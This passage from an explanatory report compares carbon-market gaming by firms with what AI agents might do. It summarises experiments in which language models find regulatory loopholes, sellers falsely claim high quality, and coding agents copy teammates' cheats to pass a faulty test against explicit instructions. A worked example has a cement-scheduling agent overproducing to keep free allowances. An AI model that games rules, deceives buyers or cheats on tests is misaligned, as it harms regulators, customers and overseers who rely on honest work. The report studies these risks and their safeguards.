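2. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, acted as a simulator. It worked out which actions each plan involved, what they would lead to and how many points they earned.
3. Training adjusted the model to make the better plans more likely in future.
4. The system turned every successful loophole into a written ban and added it to the text for the next round.

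The model had access to the regulation, its role, the scoring rules and the bans so far, but not to the list of actions the simulator recognised, the rules for their consequences or the historical repairs.

A plan that broke a ban, or that the simulator couldn't use, earned nothing. The other plans earned

$$R = \eta + q$$

where $\eta$ is 1 if the plan beat the best score so far and 0.5 if it didn't, and $q$ is the plan's rank within its group, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Training then favoured plans whose reward was above the group's average. Suppose the best score so far is 100 and the ranks are evenly spaced:

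| Plan | Points | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 2.00 | +1.00 |
| B | 120 | 1.75 | +0.75 |
| C | 90 | 1.00 | 0 |
| D | 60 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| E | 30 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| F | Breaks a ban | 0 | −1.00 |

The system bans each successful loophole, so the model has to find a different plan to keep scoring well, even though this formula doesn't mention loopholes.

In the airline environment, a traveller earns one point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. The trained model suggested booking a cheaper flight with a stopover at the real destination and getting off there. It also advised taking only hand luggage and leaving frequent-flyer accounts off such bookings. Nine of the ten later repairs closed gaps that this plan exploited. The advice about accounts seems intended to avoid the airline's penalties, which goes somewhat beyond following the letter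 of a rule.

#### How many known loopholes the model found

Gemini 3 Flash also judged the results. It compared each plan with each historical repair and decided whether the plan exploited the gap that the repair had closed. Recall is the share of repairs that matched at least one plan, and precision is the share of plans that matched a repair. Liu and colleagues compared training with three methods that used the same number of plans but left the model itself unchanged:

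| Method | Recall, real rules | Precision, real rules | Recall, planted loopholes | Recall, invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for 60 plans at once | 54% | 84% | 44% | 61% |
| Ask repeatedly, adding bans | 43% | 79% | 46% | 51% |
| Combine and alter the best plans | 53% | 79% | 52% | 59% |
| Training | 61% | 91% | 52% | 52% |

Training worked best on the real rules, but even before any training, the model found more than half of the known loopholes when asked for high-scoring plans (first row). In the invented worlds, asking for 60 plans at once worked better than training.

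The model may have read about some of these loopholes, since Liu and colleagues took them from news reports, forums and policy documents. In the drug patent environment, for example, its early plans exploited gaps that American reforms closed in 2003 and 2013, and its later plans exploited gaps that bills before Congress would close. But the results in the invented worlds suggest that the model didn't rely on memory alone.

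A language model that judges another language model can make mistakes, so people checked 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 93. They also accepted about 90% of the simulator's interpretations of plans. Liu and colleagues then tested whether the model had learned to please the simulator instead of exploiting the rules. When shown two plans, the model correctly guessed which one the simulator would prefer 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

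#### Attempts to stop it

The model often refused when asked directly to hack a system and find a loophole, but it almost never refused when asked for a high-scoring plan, even though those plans often exploited the same sorts of gap. Because the refusals depended on the wording of the request, an agent with an ordinary business goal would rarely trigger them. The model also flagged only 37% of its own loopholes as exploitative, and mostly missed those that relied on unclear procedures or on how several rules interact.

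Liu and colleagues also multiplied the penalties in the scoring rules by up to 20. In a social media environment, a factor of 20 would raise the penalty for a suspended account from 100 points to 2,000. The model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the known ones. This makes sense because gaming keeps to the rules, so larger penalties for breaking them don't affect it.

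Changes to the training method helped little. The most effective one, which made the model's plans less varied, cut recall from 70% to 57% in three environments. If each environment has ten repairs, as the figures suggest, the drop is only four repairs out of 30.

Banning loopholes one at a time had mixed results. Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five environments, and the model kept finding new loopholes, including 65 in the airline environment. Many bans targeted the wording or the score and left the underlying gap open, so some later plans reused the same trick in language that sounded more compliant. But the bans also made exploitation harder. Scores peaked early in most of the environments, and in four of the five environments the system accepted no plans in the last round.

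Four other downloadable models found 46–52% of the known loopholes, so the behaviour isn't unique to Qwen. Liu and colleagues didn't test the leading companies' closed models. Their model wrote plans without carrying them out, and no real institution had a chance to object. Every regulation in the set had a known loophole, so the 61% doesn't measure how common loopholes are in regulations generally.

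### Sellers who lie about quality

SocioHack is mostly about gaming, but Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to fraud in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*. In their simulated online marketplace, TruthMarketTwin, sellers know the quality of their goods, but buyers find out only after paying. OpenAI's GPT-4o played all the sellers and buyers.

A seller makes $4 on a high-quality product, $1 on a low-quality one, and $6 by selling a low-quality product as high-quality. At first only public ratings discouraged lying. The researchers then let sellers attach a warrant, which is an $8 stake on the claim that a product is high-quality. A buyer can challenge the claim for $1 and receives the stake if it was false. A liar who loses a challenge ends up $2 worse off. If $p$ is the chance of a challenge, honesty pays better when

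$$6 - 8p < 4$$

so buyers need to challenge only a little more than a quarter of false claims.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Sales with false claims | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |

False claims fell from about 13% of sales to 3%. Even without warrants, most sales were honest, although lying always earned more on a single sale. Either the ratings had some effect or the agents weren't pursuing only profit.

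The researchers also asked sellers about their plans before they acted. In the market with ratings only, every seller intended to exploit the end of the game, when bad ratings no longer matter, and 63% considered leaving and returning under a new identity. The agents may have got these ideas from the questions, so these figures are weaker evidence than the false claims.

Warrants worked less well under some kinds of pressure. In further tests, the researchers let sellers exchange messages and planted news of money troubles in those messages. With warrants, false claims almost disappeared when the news was about higher platform fees or debt. When it was about a price war, warrants made no real difference. There were 8 false claims per run with them and 10 without.

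Markets with seller messages but no warrants had only 7 to 10 false claims per run, compared with 46 in the original market without messages. Letting sellers talk may therefore have reduced lying more than the warrants did, and Lei and colleagues don't explain why. The experiment used one older model and five runs per setting, so the direction of the warrant effect is more trustworthy than its size.

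### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents copy one another's cheating. He gave them programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test and told agents to report a problem they couldn't solve. Cheating here therefore means breaking an explicit rule. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

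| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same, plus a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| An accepted cheat, plus a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
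| An unmarked cheat, plus a warning | 20% |

These figures come from separate experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. The large differences suggest that agents took the acceptance of a cheat as a kind of permission. But the cheats also showed agents how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass, which may be why a third of them copied the cheats even after a rejection. Punishing the cheater reduced cheating, but most agents still cheated.

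Agents sometimes cheated without an example to copy. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 44% cheated. Among agents who also had no examples but weren't told this, 6% cheated.

Vaid also linked 256 agents in a network, where each saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater. Within three rounds, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30%. When honest agents posted warnings, it grew to only 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread may depend heavily on the task.

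How often agents cheat also depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so a good result in one experiment may not carry over to another.

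## Which gaming patterns would carry over to AI agents

None of the agents in these experiments on loopholes and cheating worked in a real carbon market, so the results can't show directly whether agents would repeat what firms did there. The answer probably differs from one kind of gaming to another, depending on four questions:

- Can an agent find the gap by reading and searching the rules?
- Can it use the gap with actions it controls, such as setting output, choosing a method or placing orders?
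- Does it need human accomplices or false identities?
- Would the things that deterred firms deter an agent?

In the table, "shown" means that AI systems have behaved this way in experiments with other rules. "Inferred" means that the answer follows from how the pattern worked for firms, and "unknown" means that the answer isn't clear from either kind of evidence. All the safeguards are inferred from what worked on firms.

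| Pattern | Can it find the gap? | Can it act alone? | Accomplices or false identities? | Would the same things deter it? | Safeguard most likely to hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising output to reach a threshold | Yes (inferred) | Yes, if it schedules production (inferred) | No (inferred) | Only the extra costs (inferred) | Allowances in proportion to output |
| Making more waste gas | Yes (inferred) | Only if it runs the process (inferred) | Plant staff, if it doesn't (inferred) | Unknown | A strict cap on the waste rate, or a legal duty to destroy the gas |
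| Choosing a high baseline | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | No (inferred) | Little deterred firms (inferred) | A baseline set by someone else |
| False data | Yes (shown) | Typed figures yes, physical samples no (inferred) | Often (inferred) | Partly (shown) | Repeat measurements by an independent party |
| Arbitrage between two sets of rules | Yes (shown) | Yes, if it can sign contracts or trade (inferred) | For tax fraud, not for legal swaps (inferred) | Not from legal swaps (inferred) | Closing the gap for everyone |
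| Price manipulation | Yes, by trial and error (shown) | Yes, if it trades enough (inferred) | No (shown) | Unknown | Holding limits, many traders and a stock of saved permits |

Choosing a baseline is probably the easiest of these for an agent, because it requires only paperwork. West, Bomfim and Haya calculated seven alternative baselines for each of their forest projects. An agent could calculate hundreds, using different methods, reference areas and risk maps, and submit the highest one that the rules allow.

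Picking the highest permitted baseline inflates credits even if no single baseline is biased. Suppose the permitted baselines scatter independently around the true figure in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 30%. The highest of seven would on average be about 40% too high, and the highest of 600 about 93% too high. In the invented forest, where a project reduces clearing from 1,000 hectares a year to 800, the developer deserves 100,000 credits. It would get about 300,000 by picking the highest of seven baselines and about 560,000 with the highest of 600. Real baselines for the same forest share much of their data, so trying more of them would inflate credits less than this.

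It is harder for an agent to fake data when doing so requires physical work. An agent can fill in a cookstove survey in seconds, but it can't rebuild a broken stove before the surveyor arrives. The fraud at CQC also depended on colleagues, some of whom eventually exposed it. If an agent reads the sensors, writes the report and files it, nobody has to ask a colleague to lie. Automation may therefore remove colleagues who could object, a safeguard that carbon markets have relied on without planning to.

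In experiments, pricing agents have kept prices high without communicating with each other, but nobody seems to have tested for price manipulation by an agent that trades both permits and electricity, as the power companies in Los Angeles did.

### A cement plant run for profit

An agent can game a threshold without looking for a loophole. Suppose a cement company has an agent schedule production at a plant that has historically made 1 million tonnes of clinker a year, and customers will buy 820,000 tonnes.

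Under the current rules, the plant keeps all its allowances if its two-year average output is 850,000 tonnes, a drop of exactly 15%. At 849,000 tonnes it loses 15.1% of them, because once the drop exceeds 15%, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/1842* (2019) cuts the allocation by the same percentage as output.

With the current benchmark and the 90% share that applies in 2028, the full allocation is 590,400 allowances. An allowance cost €82.56 in late August 2026, according to S&P Global's *EU carbon prices retreat from one-month highs as market awaits 2026 allocations* (2026), which the example rounds to €80. The company tells the agent to maximise

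$$\text{profit} = 30s - 50u + 80\,(A - 0.8q)$$

Here $s$ is the clinker that customers buy, at a margin of €30 a tonne before carbon costs, and $u$ is clinker that nobody buys, which costs €50 a tonne to make. Both of these amounts are invented. Output $q$ is the sum of $s$ and $u$, $A$ is the number of free allowances, and the plant emits 0.8 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker. If the plant repeats the same plan every year, the agent's options look like this:

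| Output | Unsold clinker | Profit before carbon | Free allowances | Allowances to buy | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 t | 0 | €24.0m | 472,000 | 168,000 | €10.6m |
| 820,000 t | 0 | €24.6m | 484,000 | 172,000 | €10.9m |
| 840,000 t | 20,000 t | €23.6m | 496,000 | 176,000 | €9.5m |
| 850,000 t | 30,000 t | €23.1m | 590,000 | 90,000 | €15.9m |
| 860,000 t | 40,000 t | €22.6m | 590,000 | 98,000 | €14.8m |

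The agent chooses 850,000 tonnes. The company makes 30,000 tonnes of clinker it can only pile up or throw away, emits an extra 24,000 tonnes of CO2, and earns about €5 million a year more than if it had made only what it could sell.

The agent's objective doesn't include a threshold, and the agent doesn't need to know why the rule exists. Its records would show an ordinary production schedule, with no sign of a plan to cheat. This is still gaming, and verification wouldn't stop it, because the plant really did make 850,000 tonnes. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/772* (2025) now requires authorities to withhold free allowances from a plant that has no verified output report, but this plant would have one.

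The result depends on how the agent searches. Starting from 820,000 tonnes, the company loses about €67 on each extra tonne until output reaches the threshold. An agent that learned by making small changes would see profit fall and return to its original output, much as the simulated companies in InvestESG gave up greenwashing. An agent that can read the regulation would calculate the profit past the threshold.

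An agent in charge of several plants would have a cheaper option. Branger and colleagues put the cost of moving clinker by road at about €8.60 a tonne per 100 km. Suppose the company shifts 30,000 tonnes of production to the first plant from a busier one 200 km away. The transport costs about €0.5 million, and the first plant keeps 106,000 allowances worth €8.5 million. As long as the busier plant stays above its own threshold, the company gains about €8 million without making any unwanted clinker.

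The company could prevent this by having the agent plan as if allowances always moved in proportion to output. The plan for 850,000 tonnes would then appear to earn only €8.8 million, and the agent would stop at 820,000. But the company would give up about €5 million a year, so regulators can't count on companies to do this. If regulators made the real allocation proportional, the agent would stop at 820,000 without that instruction.

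The incentive should shrink as the EU phases out free allowances for cement. At the 51.5% free share planned for 2030, the gain from the unsold clinker would be about €1.4 million a year. Under current law, the gain disappears by 2034.

The arithmetic follows from the rule, but nobody seems to have given this task to a language model. A general-purpose model might notice the waste and ask its operator whether to go ahead, although SocioHack's results suggest it wouldn't refuse outright.

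### Why firms and agents might behave alike

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's reward function to a contract. A complete contract would specify what happens after every action in every situation. Economists have long known that people can't write one, and the paper argues that badly specified rewards are just as routine and for largely the same reasons. Carbon markets provide examples of most of them:

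| Why a contract is incomplete | Example from carbon markets | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the case | Carousel fraud with allowances | Side effects that the designer didn't foresee |
| Covering it costs too much | Visiting every cookstove | Engineering work that the designer skips |
| Nobody can observe or verify it | Emissions without the project | Goals that nobody knows how to train for |
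| The parties expect to revise it | Benchmarks updated every few years | Rewards revised after release |
| One side hides what it knows | Factories that know how low their waste rate could go | A system that hides information to keep its current reward |

In 2018, the last counterpart was mostly a worry about future systems. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same argument to language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to assign the right reward to each.

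Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also see an important difference between employees and AI agents. An employee has their own goals, so an employer has to pay them to pursue the employer's. An AI agent's goal comes from its designer, so in principle the two conflict only when the reward the designer wrote down differs from what the designer wanted.

This is less reassuring than it sounds in a carbon market, because the regulator has an incomplete contract with the firm, and the firm has another with its agent. The cement agent did exactly what the company wanted, and the gap was in the regulator's rule. Making agents more faithful to their owners wouldn't close that gap, and an agent that misreads its owner's goal adds a second problem.

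In *When AIs Start Hacking*, the computer security expert Bruce Schneier (2021) wrote that an AI system needs rules that a computer can process, a defined goal, and feedback on how well it is doing before it can find a new loophole. He expected the ambiguity of most human rules to protect them for a while, but he thought tax and finance were more exposed because they are closer to a set of calculations. A year earlier, in *Hacking the Tax Code*, Schneier (2020) had described using machine learning to find new loopholes as science fiction.

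Carbon markets meet some of these conditions better than others. An allocation formula is precise and the goal is money, but feedback is slow because a plant receives its free allowances only once a year. Ambiguity also offers less protection than it did, because language models can read an unclear rule and estimate its consequences without trying it out.

Schneier illustrated the danger with Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to run cleaner during emissions tests and knew that this was cheating. He argued that an AI system could arrive at the same trick without understanding that it harmed anyone or broke the law. Current language models can usually explain why Volkswagen's trick was wrong, so this part of the argument is out of date. But the model in SocioHack failed to recognise most of its own loopholes as exploitative, so a model that can explain cheating in general may still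 fail to notice it in its own plan. Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* reports that Schneier worries more about systems that exploit a gap inadvertently than about systems told to look for one. The cement agent is an example of inadvertent exploitation.

There is also some evidence that skill at finding loopholes transfers between rule systems. Liu and colleagues trained a model only on real regulations, then tested it on planted loopholes in rules it hadn't seen. The best of several saved versions found over 15 percentage points more of the loopholes than models trained directly on those rules. Choosing the best version inflates the result, but it still suggests that an agent wouldn't need training on carbon markets to find gaps in them.

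Rules with thresholds have also produced similar behaviour in other industries. Branger and colleagues cite research showing that carmakers adjusted fuel-economy ratings to qualify for better tax treatment, and that managers react strongly when a bonus depends on reaching a target. The behaviour seems to come largely from the threshold, which would affect an AI agent's calculations in the same way.

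### Where the comparison breaks down

Firms lobby for rules that suit them, whereas the agents in the experiments had to take the rules as given. A company could use an agent to draft its lobbying material, but its influence would still come from the jobs it provides, its money and its contacts.

Agents also can't be sent to prison. The experiments with warrants and audits suggest that other penalties can sometimes affect them. But a fine that arrives three years later affects an agent only if someone has built that risk into its objective or told it to consider it.

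Firms also employ people who may object. When Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds at large American companies, they found that employees had exposed more of them than auditors had. A company that replaces a compliance team with agents loses these potential whistleblowers, unless developers train agents to raise concerns. This seems possible, since one model in Vaid's experiments reported the faulty test every time it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

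Contracts between people also rely on much that isn't written down. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, one party promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. The contract doesn't mention hurricanes, but both sides understand that a storm could destroy the crop, and a court would probably take this into account. A plant manager who ordered 30,000 tonnes of clinker to be thrown away might similarly worry about how it would look to a regulator or a journalist. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mainly propose building AI systems that can fill gaps in their instructions from law and custom, as people do.

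Agents are much easier to regulate than firms in one respect, because investigators can run them again. Branger and colleagues could only estimate what each cement plant would have produced without the old thresholds. A regulator could give an agent the same plant twice, once with the threshold and once with a proportional rule, and compare the production schedules it chooses. This works only if the company keeps the version of the agent it used, along with its instructions and data. The agent might also behave better than usual if it recognises the test.

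Gaming and its remedies both spread faster among AI agents because many agents can be copies of the same model. A trick that one manager discovers may take years to reach other companies. If hundreds of companies use the same model, they could all start using a trick in the same week without communicating. The developer could also correct all the copies at once by training the model to stop, though companies that run their own downloaded copies might never install the correction.

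The record of what firms did is biased towards schemes that someone noticed, which may be cruder than those that went unnoticed. In a later study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only about a third of frauds at large American companies are detected. They looked at companies that had to change auditors when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, since the new auditors had good reason to look hard. Their estimate covers corporate fraud in general, and the share for carbon markets is unknown. The record is also biased in the other direction, because researchers rarely write about a loophole that every firm ignored.

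### Profits that firms didn't take

Firms have ignored quite a few gaps in the rules, and even ordinary savings. Power companies missed most of the possible savings from trading in the first two years of the American SO2 market, according to a 2000 study by Curtis Carlson and colleagues.

In 2008–2012, firms in the EU ETS could surrender international credits instead of some of their allowances. By the end of 2012 a credit cost less than €1 and an allowance about €6 or €7, so a firm allowed to use 10,000 credits could save more than €50,000. Helene Naegele found that many firms still didn't use all the credits they were allowed. She attributes this to the fixed costs of trading, which for most firms came mainly from trading certificates of any kind rather than from using international credits.

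Marc Baudry, Anouk Faure and Simon Quemin estimated how large these costs would have to be to explain how firms traded in the same period. Their answer was about €10,000 a year plus €1 per allowance. Consider a small factory with 1,000 spare allowances:

| Allowance price | Gain from selling with those costs | Gain if an agent cuts the fixed cost to €500 |
|---|---|---|
| €8 | −€3,000 | €6,500 |
| €80 | €69,000 | €78,500 |

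At a price of €8, the factory does better not to sell its allowances, and an agent would change that decision. At €80 it would sell even without an agent, so higher prices have already removed much of the reason to stay out of the market. An agent also can't eliminate every cost, because someone still has to open an account, pass identity checks and approve the trades.

Selling spare allowances isn't gaming, and a market works better when more firms do it. But the inattention that keeps some firms from selling has also limited gaming. Some HFC-23 factories left credits unclaimed for years, and firms that ignored cheap international credits kept some very low-quality ones out of the EU ETS, at least for a while. An AI agent that checks every option every day would find both the useful trades and the harmful ones.

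The cement data give a rough idea of how much more gaming there might have been if firms had paid closer attention. In the countries with low demand, the estimates by Branger and colleagues imply that companies would have lost 19.4 million allowances under the thresholds if nobody had gamed them. Companies had strong incentives and a simple rule to game, and they won back 13.3 million of these without AI, which left 6.1 million. Even perfect scheduling by AI agents could therefore have increased the gaming by less than half. The true figure is probably much smaller, because some of the remaining plants were so far below a threshold that gaming would have lost money.

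Agents could make more difference where finding ways to game the rules is tedious, as with forest baselines, or where each gain is too small to justify a manager's time. A 50-tonne discrepancy worth €4,000 may not justify a consultant's fee, but an agent could look for one at every site a company owns.

### AI in carbon markets in 2026

There is little public information about AI agents in carbon markets, and most of it is about research and monitoring rather than decisions about what to trade or report.

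*GreenIQ* (Fagbohun, Yashwanth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of five language-model agents that collect information on carbon markets, write reports, check them, draw charts and translate the results. The main research agent uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to the paper, the system cuts the time needed for this kind of research by 99.2% and the cost by 99.7%.

Several of the researchers work for companies in the field, and the evaluation relied on 16 AI personas imitating experts, so the quality of the reports is uncertain. The system doesn't trade or file emissions reports. But it can combine regulations with a client's own data, which is what an agent needs to do to work out that a plant is just below a threshold.

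Firms already use algorithms to trade allowance futures, as they do with other commodities. How many of these algorithms use language models isn't public. Software companies such as Persefoni and Watershed also sell AI tools that help firms calculate their carbon footprints. These footprints are mostly for investors and customers, so an error in one doesn't directly change how many allowances a firm owes.

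AI also helps people who check claims. Companies that rate carbon credits apply machine learning to satellite images of forests, and Climate TRACE, a coalition of research groups and companies, uses similar methods to estimate emissions from individual power stations and factories. These estimates can help identify suspicious reports, but they are usually too rough to replace reporting.

EU rules still require an accredited verifier, with a lead auditor and a separate reviewer, to verify each emissions report. An AI tool can help them read documents but can't take over their legal role. But if the firm and the verifier use the same model, the verifier's tool may miss what the firm's tool missed. SocioHack's result on self-criticism suggests this is a real risk, although nobody seems to have tested it on emissions reports.

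Regulators could use agents to look for loopholes before a rule takes effect. Liu and colleagues suggest having a model attack a draft regulation and asking experts to check the gaps it reports. On real rules, about 13% of the model's distinct plans matched no known repair. Experts are needed to check these plans because some may be new loopholes and others may not work. Schneier expected such tools to favour defenders in the long run, but he thought the danger would be greatest during the transition, while old, untested rules are still in force.

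### Who is liable

Under the EU ETS, the company that operates a plant must report its emissions and surrender allowances, whatever software it uses. Some of these duties don't depend on intent. Two Swedish companies in the Billerud paper group missed the deadline for surrendering allowances because of an internal administrative failure, although they had enough in their accounts. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice held that they still had to pay the penalty for each tonne. A company whose AI agent missed the deadline would presumably have to pay it too.

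The EU's ban on market manipulation also covers allowances. It applies to trades, including those by algorithms, that give misleading signals or push a price to an artificial level, and regulators don't have to prove intent. Member states must be able to fine a company at least €15 million or 15% of its annual turnover. Firms that specialise in algorithmic trading must also test their systems and have controls that can stop those systems. A cement company that buys allowances only for itself usually doesn't need a licence as an investment firm, so fewer of these requirements may apply to its AI agent.

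Companies have tried to blame their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for the wrong advice it gave a passenger. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system they developed or used caused the harm autonomously.

Criminal fraud is harder to prove, because prosecutors generally have to show that a person knew about the deception or intended it. Suppose a manager tells an agent to get the highest defensible number of credits and doesn't read what it files. If the agent invents survey results, the company may have to cancel the credits and pay a civil penalty, but it is unclear whether anyone has committed a crime. This gives companies a reason not to check what their agents file. Regulators could counter this by requiring a named person to check and sign each report,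 so that signing without checking becomes an offence in itself.

The developer of the model is harder to hold liable. The EU withdrew a proposed law on AI liability in 2025. Its new product liability rules, which cover software sold from 9 December 2026, let individuals claim compensation for injury, property damage or lost data. A regulator that issued too many allowances or a company that bought worthless credits can't claim under these rules.

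Nobody is liable for legal gaming. The company with 30,000 tonnes of unwanted clinker reported its output truthfully and received the allowances it was due under the formula, so the regulator's only remedy is to change the formula.
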